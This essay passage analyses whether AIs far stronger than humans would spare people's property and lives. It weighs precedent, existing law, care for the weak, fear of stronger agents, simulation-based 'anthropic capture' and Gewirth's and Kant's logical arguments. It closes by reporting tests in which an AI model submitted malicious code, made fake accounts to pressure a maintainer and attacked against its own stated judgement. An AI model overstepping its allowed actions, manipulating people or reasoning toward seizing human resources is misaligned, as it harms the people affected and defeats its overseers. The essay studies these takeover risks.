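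The precedent argument is weakest when people are far less capable than every AI, with nothing in between. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recognises that if an obvious line separates a minority from everyone else, each member of the majority expects the others to join in robbing the minority. Afterwards, the robbery looks like a special case that nobody will repeat. The post therefore recommends having a wide range of robots and human–robot hybrids under a single system of law, so that no such line exists. But if the difference in ability is very large, AIs that can measure it will still be able to tell who falls on which side.

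Mind inspection would also weaken the argument, because an AI that could read another's intentions would not need to guess them from how the other had treated people. Assadi doubts that AIs will be able to do this reliably, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and because an AI that helped to build a joint enforcer might hide a back door in it. Inspection also cannot show an AI what intentions its partners will form later.

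### Existing law as a ready-made agreement

Strong AIs would need a way to decide who owns what, and human law already provides an answer that every AI knows. Assadi calls the security of property a focal point, or Schelling point. To replace it, the AIs would have to agree on who else to exclude and how to divide what they took, and each would have to trust that the new rules would last.

Assadi gives the example of a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man could not understand how Amazon organises its business, but Amazon does not seize his stall. The comparison leaves out the police, who would stop Amazon if it tried. In a world where the strongest AIs enforce the law, no one would police them in the same way.

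The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi's view. They had treaties with the United States, had taken up modern farming, and had adopted a government similar to the American one. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the government removed the Cherokee anyway. Assadi argues that this was irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes learned that they could not trust American promises, which made later wars worse. But although the precedent alarmed people in the Cherokee's position, it did little to weaken property rights among the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land, and they still trusted their own deeds. This fits the supplement's example of the hen.

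Existing law would have some force as a default, because a conspiracy to replace it would have to spread without alerting its opponents. That is difficult among millions of AIs and easier among three. But a focal point such as existing law matters most to parties that cannot negotiate or check each other's promises, and strong AIs might do both far better than people. If their abilities are far above ours, protecting only "agents like us" is another focal point they could settle on, and it would exclude humans.

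Filan also worries that an AI could start seizing property by accident, and that one seizure could make others more likely. If each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of 100 AIs will. Assadi hopes the other AIs would police any that did, which the United States failed to do with the settlers.

The cost of changing property rights could protect people for a time, because human wealth would be tied up in companies, loans and supply contracts that AIs also used. Suppose that separating out this wealth cost each AI 10 units, once. Seizing land that yields 3 would gain an AI 1.48 in every period, which is worth 7.4 at a discount factor of 0.8 and 14.8 at 0.9, so only the more patient AI would seize it. If the land yielded only 0.1, even an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would leave it alone, since the gain would be worth about 3.3. This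 protection does not depend on what people contribute, so it survives a very large capability gap. It weakens if more capable AIs can separate out the wealth at a lower cost.

As Assadi accepts, none of these arguments gives a single AI that can defeat everyone else a reason to hold back. At the start of 2026, Assadi put the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent, but said the available estimates of how quickly research improves software were extremely noisy.

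### Protection without power

Conquerors have often spared property they could have taken. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule, and that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. The Mongols are said to have considered killing the people of conquered China and turning their fields into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to collect taxes instead. In each case the conquered were useful, either as taxpayers or because local rulers made the country easier to govern. These cases therefore provide little evidence about how conquerors would treat a group that contributes almost nothing.

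A policy that spares a group's property can also leave the group with only a little of it. Assadi contrasts Cherokee removal with Thomas Jefferson's gentler policy, which aimed to teach Indians modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then to get the rest through sales they could not freely refuse. In Tasmania, where Assadi thinks the technological gap was largest and the two sides shared no legal system, settlers killed much of the native population and the government removed most of the survivors.

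Care for the weaker party does not depend on what that party can offer. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament compensated slave owners with £20 million and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Existing property law protected the owners. The demand for freedom came from the enslaved, who had rebelled in Jamaica less than two years before, and from campaigners who had nothing to gain. Britain also used its navy against slave ships for decades and pressed other states to sign treaties against the trade, even though the captives on those ships had no leverage over any of the governments involved.

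One caring AI could do something similar in the three-party example if it can defend people's land and refuses to work with the other AI unless people keep that land. The other AI can then get 4 alone or about 5 by agreeing, so it agrees. The threat is credible only if the caring AI would rather produce 4 alone, with people keeping their 3, than join the seizure and get 6.5. It must therefore value each unit people receive at least 0.83 times as much as a unit of its own. That is a demanding level of care, but only one of the two AIs needs it.

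Powerful agents who care about weaker ones also choose what form the protection takes. Humans feed cats and pay for their medical treatment, as Bayesian Investor observes, and they also have them spayed. In 2015 an Argentine court recognised an orangutan named Sandra as a non-human person. According to Mongabay's *Orangutan conservation and communication* (2024), such recognition remains out of reach for orangutans in many parts of the world.

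## Restraint out of uncertainty about meeting someone stronger

An AI that can defeat every rival on Earth can take what people own without fearing that it will be next. But it may not know whether it will ever meet a stronger agent. Older and more powerful AIs may exist elsewhere in the universe, and one of them may someday decide how to treat it. If that agent is kinder to those who spared the weak, even a selfish AI could gain by sparing people. People would need no leverage of their own, which may explain why versions of this idea keep appearing on internet forums.

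### A chain of civilisations

Suppose each civilisation meets a weaker one and later, with probability p, a stronger one. If the stronger side acts kindly, both get 2. If it acts selfishly, it gets 3 and the weaker side gets 0. The weaker side cannot retaliate, so in a single meeting the stronger side does better by acting selfishly.

Now suppose that every civilisation treats a weaker one the way that weaker one treated the civilisation below it. A kind civilisation gets 2 now and can expect 2p later, where p is its chance of meeting someone stronger. A selfish one gets 3 now and nothing later. Kindness is better if 2 + 2p > 3, or p > 0.5. If everyone is sure to meet someone stronger, each civilisation gets 4 in total when all are kind and 3 when all are selfish.

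Selfishness all along the chain is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being kind if the next civilisation will ignore it. The rule also discourages the punishment it depends on. Suppose civilisation B was selfish and now meets the stronger civilisation C. If C takes everything from B, the still stronger D will see that C was selfish and take everything from C. Whenever p is above 0.5, C does better to spare B, so B goes unpunished. The rule works only if D excuses C for punishing B. D then has to know what B did as well as what C did, and C has a reason to accuse B falsely.

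### Superrationality

Superrationality means choosing as if agents who reason the same way will make the same choice. It does not require a stronger agent to know how a weaker one has behaved. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term in 1983. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives a simplified version of Hofstadter's thought experiment, in which twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. A person who answers C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and a person who answers D gets $5. Whatever the others do, a person gets $5 more by answering D. But each person gets $38 if all twenty answer C, and only $5 if all twenty answer D.

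Hofstadter held that if all twenty are equally rational and decide by reasoning, they will reach the same answer, just as schoolchildren do when they divide 507 by 13. Each should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone gives the same answer, and answer C. Each choice is evidence about the others even though it doesn't cause them.

Many philosophers reject this reasoning. Causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, recommends D. In a survey Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent of philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for decision theories, and about 20 per cent gave the opposite answer. A highly capable AI might use either kind of theory.

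Oesterheld extends superrationality to agents who never interact. A large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason alike but want different things. If one of them advances the others' goals when doing so takes little from its own, that is evidence that the others are doing the same elsewhere. The agent that receives help need not be able to return it, so a strong agent can have a reason to help one that will never be useful to it.

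In one of Oesterheld's examples, people stand in a long line, and each chooses between giving $5 to the person behind them and keeping $2. Nobody can reward or punish the person ahead, so repeated dealing would not encourage giving. But if the people reason alike and none of them knows their place in the line, each should give, because the person ahead will then probably give too. Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to a civilisation that discovers a primitive one and could destroy it for its resources. If the discoverer does not know where it stands among the civilisations of the universe, it has a reason to spare the primitive one.

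Giving can be the better choice even if the agents do not reason exactly alike. Suppose each person's choice matches that of the person ahead 80 per cent of the time. Someone who gives can expect 0.8 × $5 = $4, and someone who keeps the money can expect 0.2 × $5 + $2 = $3. If the choices match only 60 per cent of the time, someone who gives can expect $3 and someone who keeps the money can expect $4, so keeping it is better.

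### When restraint pays

With or without a record of past behaviour, restraint pays if

p × r × B > c.

Here p is the chance of meeting a stronger agent, B is the benefit of being treated well by it, c is what an agent gives up by sparing the weak, and r is how much past restraint raises the chance of good treatment. A stronger agent that is kind to everyone, or to nobody, gives no reason for restraint. In the chain of civilisations, r was 1, B was 2 and c was 1.

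An AI that can expand into space may lose very little by sparing people. Matolcsi (2024) estimates in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that if sparing people delayed the AI's expansion by a year, it would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. In the table, B and c are fractions of everything the AI could otherwise have, and B is 0.5.

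| What the AI gives up to spare people (c) | p × r must be above |
|---|---|
| One hundred-millionth | 0.00000002 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1, which is impossible |

In the first row, restraint is worthwhile even if the AI sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a stronger agent and thinks restraint would raise its chance of good treatment by only one in a thousand. If people need a tenth of everything, restraint is not worthwhile even when both figures are 40 per cent. An AI that cannot leave the solar system, or that needs the Earth's surface for its first factories, would have much more to gain from taking what people use.

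The number of civilisations in the universe affects both sides of the condition. If civilisations are rare, the AI is less likely to meet a stronger one, but there are also fewer weak ones it would have to spare.

The delay before a meeting could matter more than any of these considerations. Matolcsi thinks that expanding alien civilisations are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, one would already have taken the Earth. Even if an AI and its nearest rival expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would take about 50 million years to meet. An AI with a discount factor of 0.999999 per year would value a benefit that far in the future at about 2 × 10⁻²² of its present worth, so even the least demanding restraint in the table would not be worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.99999999, it would value the benefit at about 61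 per cent. Thompson expected a superintelligence to be patient, but restraint for this reason requires far more patience than a tax on next year's zinc would.

### An agent that learns it is the strongest

Once an agent knows that nobody is stronger, p is zero and it no longer has this reason for restraint. Everyone below it can then lose the reason too. Suppose the people in Oesterheld's line learn their places. The first person has nobody ahead and keeps the $2. The second foresees this, expects nothing from the first, and also keeps the $2. The third can predict this, and the same reasoning continues down the line.

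In the chain of civilisations, the one at the top doesn't have to be certain that it is the strongest. It stops being kind once it thinks the chance of meeting a stronger one is below 50 per cent. The civilisation just below may then have no reason to be kind, even if it is sure of meeting someone stronger.

One reply is that no agent could easily learn that it is the strongest. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so other civilisations may have had a very long head start, and some may be hiding. Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might conceal their strength partly to keep one another uncertain, because if all of them displayed it, the most powerful would learn that it had nothing to fear.

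Another reply is that an agent could act on the policy it would have chosen before it learned its position. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails, when paying only loses it money. In the same way, an updateless AI would go on sparing the weak after learning that it was the strongest.

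Someone who first considers this policy after seeing tails has no selfish reason to adopt it. The AI would therefore have to become updateless while it was still unsure of its position, and then remain so even when it could gain by changing. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) notes that some self-interested reasons for following moral norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which might not last as a civilisation learns more.

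### Would people count?

A strong AI's treatment of people may be only weak evidence of how a still stronger agent will treat the AI. The two may have different origins, goals and ways of making decisions. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) argues that radically different civilisations might have trouble modelling one another, and that their choices might be only weakly correlated.

Oesterheld answers that a large number of agents can make up for weak correlation between them. If an agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. But most of these agents are in places the AI will never reach. Their cooperation would matter to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere, but not to one that cares only about its own survival.

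People might also fall outside the group that a superrational AI has reason to help. Oesterheld argues that superrational agents can safely exclude everyone who does not reason superrationally, because each superrational agent knows that this rule will never exclude it. As an illustration, Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents make decisions about this kind of cooperation that are uncorrelated with ours. Under this rule, an AI could take everything from people who do not reason superrationally and still expect good treatment from a stronger superrational agent. Oesterheld warns against excluding anyone else, because an agent that looks for excuses to do so has reason to expect that stronger agents will do the same. This warning would give some protection to people who do reason superrationally.

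Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in 2022 that people who expect such decision theories to save them misunderstand what the theories recommend. An AI that follows one cooperates when doing so better serves its goals. In a single prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the AI defects, as PrudentBot does against a program that cooperates with everyone. Soares thinks that people who build an AI they do not understand are in the rock's position, because their decision to build it cannot depend on whether it would spare them.

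Soares accepts one exception, which is that the AI would cooperate even with the rock if it expected to deal mostly with agents who punish those that don't. This is the argument from possible stronger agents, and Soares rejects it because he doubts that such agents control enough wealth to outweigh what the AI could take from people. The disagreement is therefore mainly about r and B, which people have no good way to measure.

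### What a stronger agent might reward

Bostrom gives several reasons to think that very powerful agents exist somewhere. The universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or someone may be simulating our world. He calls the agents whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale the "cosmic host". These agents might share norms, much as countries share rules of war, and a newcomer might do well to follow them in case it later came under the host's power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out what those norms are.

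These norms might not protect the weak. Bostrom lists several ways civilisations could share influence, including one vote each and more votes for the more powerful. He also thinks the host might object to an exclusive concern for human welfare. An AI could be what Bostrom calls a good cosmic citizen without being fully aligned with people, for example if it cooperated readily and had goals that limited resources could satisfy.

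Such goals would at least make restraint more attractive, much as risk aversion makes an AI willing to cooperate for less. Bostrom observes that people would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, and an AI with similar preferences would readily give up a planet to protect the rest of what it had.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether the host would have norms at all. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort is domination, not a norm. Advanced civilisations might also hide from one another, lie dormant until the universe cools, or not care what happens elsewhere. Such a civilisation would be unlikely to reward an AI for sparing people.

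The agents an AI met might also not reason superrationally. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a decision theory can recommend the best choices by its own standard without helping its users acquire more resources. If ruthless agents grow faster, they may be the ones that spread. But when kindness takes only a hundred-millionth of an agent's resources, it should hardly slow the agent down, and kind agents could put growth and defence first and keep the weak safe in small reserves.

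Even an AI that wanted a stronger agent's favour might seek it in a way that took fewer resources than sparing people. Soares suggests that it could scan people's brains while killing them and store the scans, in case aliens someday wanted to buy them. Whether those people ever lived again would depend on the aliens.

### A test that the AI cannot rule out

If the AI's world is a simulation, the stronger agent may already be watching. In a 2007 message-board post, Rolf Nelson proposed using this possibility to restrain an AI. Bostrom later discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

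Matolcsi's version begins with a future in which people have built an aligned superintelligence and spread through space. They then simulate many worlds like ours in which a misaligned AI takes over. An AI that leaves people free on Earth receives ten real planets. One that harms them gets, at best, a server to run on. A real AI that has just taken over cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is not. If q is the chance that its world is simulated, it does better to spare them when

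10q > 1 − q,

which means that q has to be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

To earn the planets, the AI must change its own code so that it will never harm people, before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is simulated. A real AI would therefore have made the change by the time it learned that its world was real. This avoids the problem of an agent that discovers it has nothing to fear, provided the AI can make the change last. People would keep the Earth, and the AI would have the rest of the reachable universe.

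Soares doubts that people in the successful worlds could afford enough rewards. Suppose a fraction s of civilisations like ours succeed, each successful one runs N simulations and offers R planets in each, and the AI gives a simulated world the same weight as a real one. The AI then spares people only if sNR > 1 − s. In total, each successful civilisation must offer more than

(1 − s)/s planets.

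The total is only 99 planets if 1 per cent of civilisations succeed, but about 4 × 10²² if success takes 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, a figure Soares uses for illustration. Matolcsi replies that the relevant probability is how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, perhaps starting from where we were 200 years ago, even though our own may already be nearly certain to fail or succeed.

Soares also asks why anyone running a simulation would reward kindness to people rather than, say, building giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants would be among those most interested in simulating this moment in history. If many other kinds of simulator were about as likely, the AI would have little idea what any of them wanted, and might ignore them all.

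Soares also argues that an AI with a good decision theory would ignore threats, since giving in to them invites more. Matolcsi's proposal avoids this objection by offering a reward and promising not to torture an AI that refuses. But the reward has the commitment problem, this time with people as the stronger party, since those in the successful worlds would already be safe when the time came to hand over the planets. Matolcsi thinks a few willing people would be enough, because the reward would be tiny compared with what a successful civilisation would own.

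Matolcsi accepts that the proposal could fail in other ways. An AI might refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. It might want something so terrible that no decent person would give it ten planets. Or it might kill a large part of humanity to secure its takeover, which it values more than the planets it would lose, and then spare the survivors.

### Tournaments between programs

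An amateur programmer looked for simpler evidence by modifying the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this version, an agent's points are also its power, which changes the payoffs in its later games. Agents can die, and those that attack others gain a reputation for it. A cooperative strategy never defects first, except against an agent that has already defected first against a peaceful one.

With the default settings, many of the cooperative strategies usually survive and nearly all the aggressive ones die out. Very occasionally, and more often under certain settings, the only survivor is a strategy called Opportunist, which copies a stronger agent's last move and defects against every weaker agent.

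The programmer thought the simulation was probably too simple and had not yet measured how much survival depends on the initial number of cooperative agents. Much of the result could come from the rules about reputation. If the program records every attack correctly, an aggressor cannot hide what it did or blame a rival, and soon faces many agents willing to defect against it. But agents separated by millions of light years might know nothing of one another's past.

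Opportunist is also the strategy people have most reason to worry about, since it behaves well only towards stronger agents. In the tournament, it has to gain power one game at a time, among agents that can turn on it while it is still weak. An AI that gained overwhelming capability in a single jump would not have to survive that stage.

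## Whether logical consistency can bind a powerful agent

An AI that knew it was the strongest agent anywhere would have no self-interested reason to spare people. Some philosophers and computer scientists think it would still have a logical reason. On their view, anyone who acts for reasons is committed to respecting others who do the same, and an agent that harms them contradicts itself. The AI's own reasoning would then constrain it, so cooperation would need no outside enforcer.

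### Safety that grows with capability

Punishment, trade and coalitions all constrain an AI less as it becomes more capable than the other parties. A constraint based on reasoning might instead grow stronger, since a more capable AI should make fewer mistakes in logic. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, want safety to rest on "mechanisms that get stronger as the agent evolves". They expect an AI's alignment with human values to fade as it changes, but they expect its rationality only to increase, because more rational AIs would outcompete the rest. AI researchers sometimes use "alignment tax" for the performance they give up to make a system safe. Kornai and colleagues promise a "safety dividend" instead, since each gain in rationality would make the system both more capable and safer.

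The proposal began with *Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014), which starts from limits that already bind every AI. For example, it is mathematically impossible to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, whatever an AI's goals, intelligence or ability to rewrite its own code. Kornai wants to bind AIs to a moral principle in the same way, so he needs a proof that does not depend on what an AI wants.

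Kornai also doubts that any physical lock would be good enough. Kornai estimates that an AI able to destroy humanity would be less dangerous than natural mass extinctions only if it made at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. Physicists know even the best-measured constants to only about 12 digits, though the comparison is loose because a failure rate is not a measurement error. It still explains why Kornai wants the proof only to stop AIs from destroying us, not to make them share human values or help people.

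### From having a purpose to respecting rights

Kornai takes the moral principle from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive it without any moral premise in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth argued from the standpoint of an agent thinking about its own actions. Each step is a judgement that the agent supposedly cannot deny without contradicting itself:

1. I act, or intend to act, for some purpose.
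2. I regard that purpose as good, at least by my own standard.
3. I could not act for any purpose at all without freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I claim this right only because I am an agent with purposes, so I must hold that every such agent has it too.

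Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect, as well as its own.

Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips. By its own standard, more paperclips are good. It cannot make them if someone switches it off or cuts its power, so it needs something like freedom and well-being. Many AI safety researchers would accept this, since they expect almost any goal to give an AI reason to keep itself running and gather resources. Kornai points out that Gewirth's third step is a stronger version of the same claim. But those researchers see this tendency as a danger, and the rest of Gewirth's argument has to show how it leads to protection for others.

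Critics object most to the fifth step, which moves from needing something to having a right to it. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that an agent can need things in any society but can claim rights only where people share rules for making such claims. Without those rules, claiming a right would be like presenting a cheque in a society with no money.

Gewirth replied that an agent who refuses this step contradicts itself. If it denies having the right, it must accept that others are allowed to take its freedom away, although it has just judged that it must have that freedom. But these two judgements conflict only if they are of the same kind. A chess player who needs to keep her queen to win can accept without contradiction that her opponent is allowed to take it, while trying to prevent that.

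Bernard Williams made a similar point in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). An agent can oppose interference without claiming that anything forbids it, because an agent deciding what to do is not laying down rules for everyone. Williams quoted the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who would strike down an attacking tiger without thinking the tiger was in the wrong.

What follows at the sixth step depends on what the agent meant by "ought" at the fifth.

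| Meaning of "ought" | What the agent claims for itself | What it must then grant to others |
|---|---|---|
| Required by my purposes | My purposes require that nobody stop me | Each agent's purposes require that nobody stop it |
| Binding on everyone | Everyone has a duty not to stop me | Everyone has a duty not to stop any agent |

Only the second meaning protects people, because under the first the AI could agree that people have every reason to defend themselves against it and still keep taking their zinc.

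Other critics have attacked the conclusion directly. Kornai quotes Nielsen, who thought Gewirth's central thesis "just has to be wrong", and Bond, who complained that "moral evil is reduced to logical error". Kornai accepts Bond's description and reasons that if wickedness is a kind of intellectual incompetence, more competent AIs will restrain less competent ones. To answer Nielsen, he wanted to replace the philosophical argument with a formal proof.

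### What a computer has checked

Five years later, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) produced one in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*. They wrote Gewirth's argument in a formal language and checked it with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. An ordinary laptop verifies the proof in under a second.

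The check shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote down. They also used a second program to find a model, with one individual and two possible situations, in which all the axioms hold, so they do not contradict one another. Neither result shows whether the axioms are true, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did not set out to defend Gewirth's theory.

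They found that the proof needed premises that Gewirth had not stated. Three of these premises connect need to right:

- If an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be so.
- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible.
- Something is possible exactly when nobody interferes with it.

An agent's freedom and well-being are necessarily good for it, so the first premise implies that the agent ought to have them. The second implies that it ought to be possible for the agent to have them, and the third that it ought to be the case that nobody interferes. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right as an obligation of noninterference, so the agent has a right to its freedom and well-being.

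The first premise contains the inference MacIntyre and Williams rejected. In the formal language, "good" always means good for a particular agent, but "ought" is not tied to any agent. The premise therefore turns what one agent needs into an obligation that holds for everyone. Someone who rejects Gewirth's fifth step can reject this premise and still accept everything the computer verified.

Given the premise, the proof extends easily from one agent to all agents, because the only fact it uses about the agent is that the agent acts for a purpose. Gewirth's full argument runs to 380 pages, but a critic can now identify the point of disagreement in one line.

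### Reasons that everyone could act on

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, take a different approach, drawn from Immanuel Kant. They start from the idea that a reason that justifies an action for one agent justifies it for anyone to whom the reason applies. Their generalisation principle requires that an agent be able to rationally believe its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted on them.

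In the main example, a shopper steals a watch because they want a new one and can get away with it, since the shop has no guards or cameras. But many other customers also want a watch and could steal one just as easily. If they all did, the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system. The shopper could then no longer get away with stealing one, so the plan fails the test.

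In symbols, let C(x) mean that the reasons apply to agent x, and A(x) that x carries out the action. Agent a's plan passes only if a can rationally believe that this is possible:

C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)).

In words, the reasons apply to agent a, a acts on them, and so does everyone else to whom they apply. The reasons must be the agent's real ones, stated as generally as the agent holds them. Suppose an ambulance driver turns on the siren to get to a meeting with the boss. The driver can't pass the test by mentioning the boss if the driver would also use the siren to get to the day-care centre on time.

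Hooker and Kim's principle differs from superrationality, which treats one agent's choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Hooker and Kim do not predict that other people will steal if the shopper does.

In that paper the principle binds the human programmer. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, extend it to machines that act on reasons of their own. They argue that behaviour counts as an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons explain it, and that incoherent reasons explain nothing. Since they take ethical principles to be the conditions for having coherent reasons, they conclude that no autonomous action is unethical. Hooker (2018), in an earlier paper with the same title, argues that an autonomous machine would not reprogram itself to get around ethics, because doing so would be unethical.

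Much of what Hooker and Kim claim is true by definition. If a machine killed everyone for incoherent reasons, they would have to classify the killing as mere behaviour, like a hiccup, but that classification would not have protected anyone.

The watch example also suggests that the generalisation principle restrains an AI least when the capability gap is largest. Suppose an AI takes people's zinc because it wants zinc and nobody can stop it. Only an agent with overwhelming capability has the second reason, and there can be only one such agent at a time. If every agent with both reasons took the zinc, people still could not stop it. The AI's plan therefore passes the test, whereas the shopper's plan failed because shops can respond to theft.

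Hooker and Kim have another principle that would forbid the theft, and they use it to argue that autonomous machines would not take over. Under this principle, an agent should not choose a plan that it must rationally believe interferes with another agent's plan. If an agent overrides someone else for some reason, it has to grant that the other could have the same reason to override it. Hooker and Kim think the agent would then be endorsing interference with its own decisions, which is a contradiction. The chess player is a problem for them as well as for Gewirth, because she can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen, yet she doesn't endorse the capture.

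McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that this principle forbids too much. If two guests at a party want the last slice of brie, the one who gets there first defeats the other's plan but does nothing wrong. Similarly, an AI and people could want the same land or energy. If neither may interfere with the other's plans, neither can use the resource. If some interference is acceptable, they need a further rule about who gets what.

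McDonald also raises Hegel's complaint that Kant's universal-law test is an "empty formalism". To make the test precise, the computer scientist Taylor Olson (2026) has written a formal logic that takes account of an agent's purposes and does not require people to list their moral intuitions in advance.

### Would a harmful "friendly" AI be incoherent?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) bases a similar hope on what an AI would know about itself. The title refers to an imagined AI that is programmed to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Such an AI would know that its concepts are vague, that its designers make mistakes and that its reasoning can go wrong. Yet it carries on even when the programmers tell it that the drip is an example of such an error.

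Loosemore argues that no superintelligence could tolerate the contradiction between knowing that it is fallible and acting as if it were infallible. In his view, it would redesign itself to consider as much context as possible, and would protect the part of its program that checks its plans against what the programmers intended.

This is plausible for an AI that is trying to do what its programmers meant. It would treat the drip as a guess about their wishes, and their protests would be good evidence that it had guessed wrong. But an AI could understand that nobody wanted the drip and still have a goal that the drip satisfies. In that case the mistake is in the goal the programmers gave it, not in its reasoning.

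Yudkowsky, one of the people Loosemore was answering, had pointed out that even an AI designed to keep its programmers satisfied might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore objects that the AI was supposed to ask them first. That requirement would stop the AI only if asking took priority over satisfying them, and logic alone does not settle which takes priority.

### Intelligence without good goals

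Most AI safety researchers who worry about takeover accept what Bostrom in 2012 called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a slightly narrower version that excludes goals too complicated for an agent to work with and goals about the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to be less capable. It names Kornai's use of Gewirth as an example of the opposing view.

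Armstrong's main argument is that anyone who denies the thesis must accept very strong claims. Suppose no highly capable agent could have some goal G. Then a society that badly wanted to build such an agent would fail even with a million years and enormous resources. Neither training nor evolution could produce one. The society could not even pursue G effectively itself, although people have pursued many strange and terrible goals with great skill.

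The orthogonality thesis concerns which AIs could exist and gives little indication of which ones developers are likely to build. Intelligence here means only the ability to achieve goals effectively. Kornai claims that an error-free version of Gewirth's argument would "trump" the thesis for any AI able to understand it. But an AI could be inconsistent about rights and still be extremely good at making paperclips, so even a sound proof would not refute Armstrong's version of the thesis.

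Greater consistency may not improve an agent's values. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models' choices came closer to fitting a single ranking. Some of those rankings placed lives in certain countries above lives in others, or the AI's own well-being above that of some people. The more consistent models did not reliably have better values, though choices in a questionnaire may not predict how a model acts.

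### When an AI does not mind being inconsistent

Gewirth's argument for restraint is probably invalid without the added premise about obligation. Even if it were sound, it could fail to restrain an AI that does not care about contradicting itself, or one that accepts the argument but does not count people as agents.

An AI could still violate people's rights even if a sound proof showed that doing so was wrong. It would not have to contradict itself, because "I ought not to take this zinc" and "I am taking this zinc" can both be true. Kornai gives the human example of thinking "I know I shouldn't, but" with every slice of cheesecake. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose a logic that allows for such cases, since it can represent what an agent should do after breaking an obligation.

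Kornai concedes that contradiction causes only mild pain and that people live with it all the time. An AI might treat consistency as one value among several. If it lost 1 unit of utility by contradicting itself and gained 6 by taking everything from people, it would take everything. Logic would bind the AI only if it put acting on its moral conclusions ahead of everything else it wants.

Kornai and colleagues call this Hume's problem, because Hume thought that reason is and ought only to be the slave of the passions. They expect powerful AIs to combine a part that makes deductions with a part that learns by optimising some measure, and they do not claim to know which should control the other. They propose testing different designs in a sandbox where an AI can act only by producing proofs, on tasks that progress from understanding formulas to moral reasoning. They say that much of this remains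 a research plan. If an AI always let moral conclusions overrule its other goals, it would do so because its designers had managed to make it that way, which is hard to distinguish from the alignment that Kornai and colleagues hoped to do without.

Kornai's other answer relies on competition between AIs and on a theorem Kornai hopes can be proved: that any system of logic more powerful than one containing Gewirth's proof must also yield Gewirth's principle. The best reasoners would then all accept the principle and could restrain the rest. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof does not provide such a theorem. Even if it did, an AI could use the better logic and ignore its moral conclusions, and nobody could restrain that AI if it were also the strongest.

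Current models sometimes act against their own stated judgements. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, although no harm resulted.

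Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

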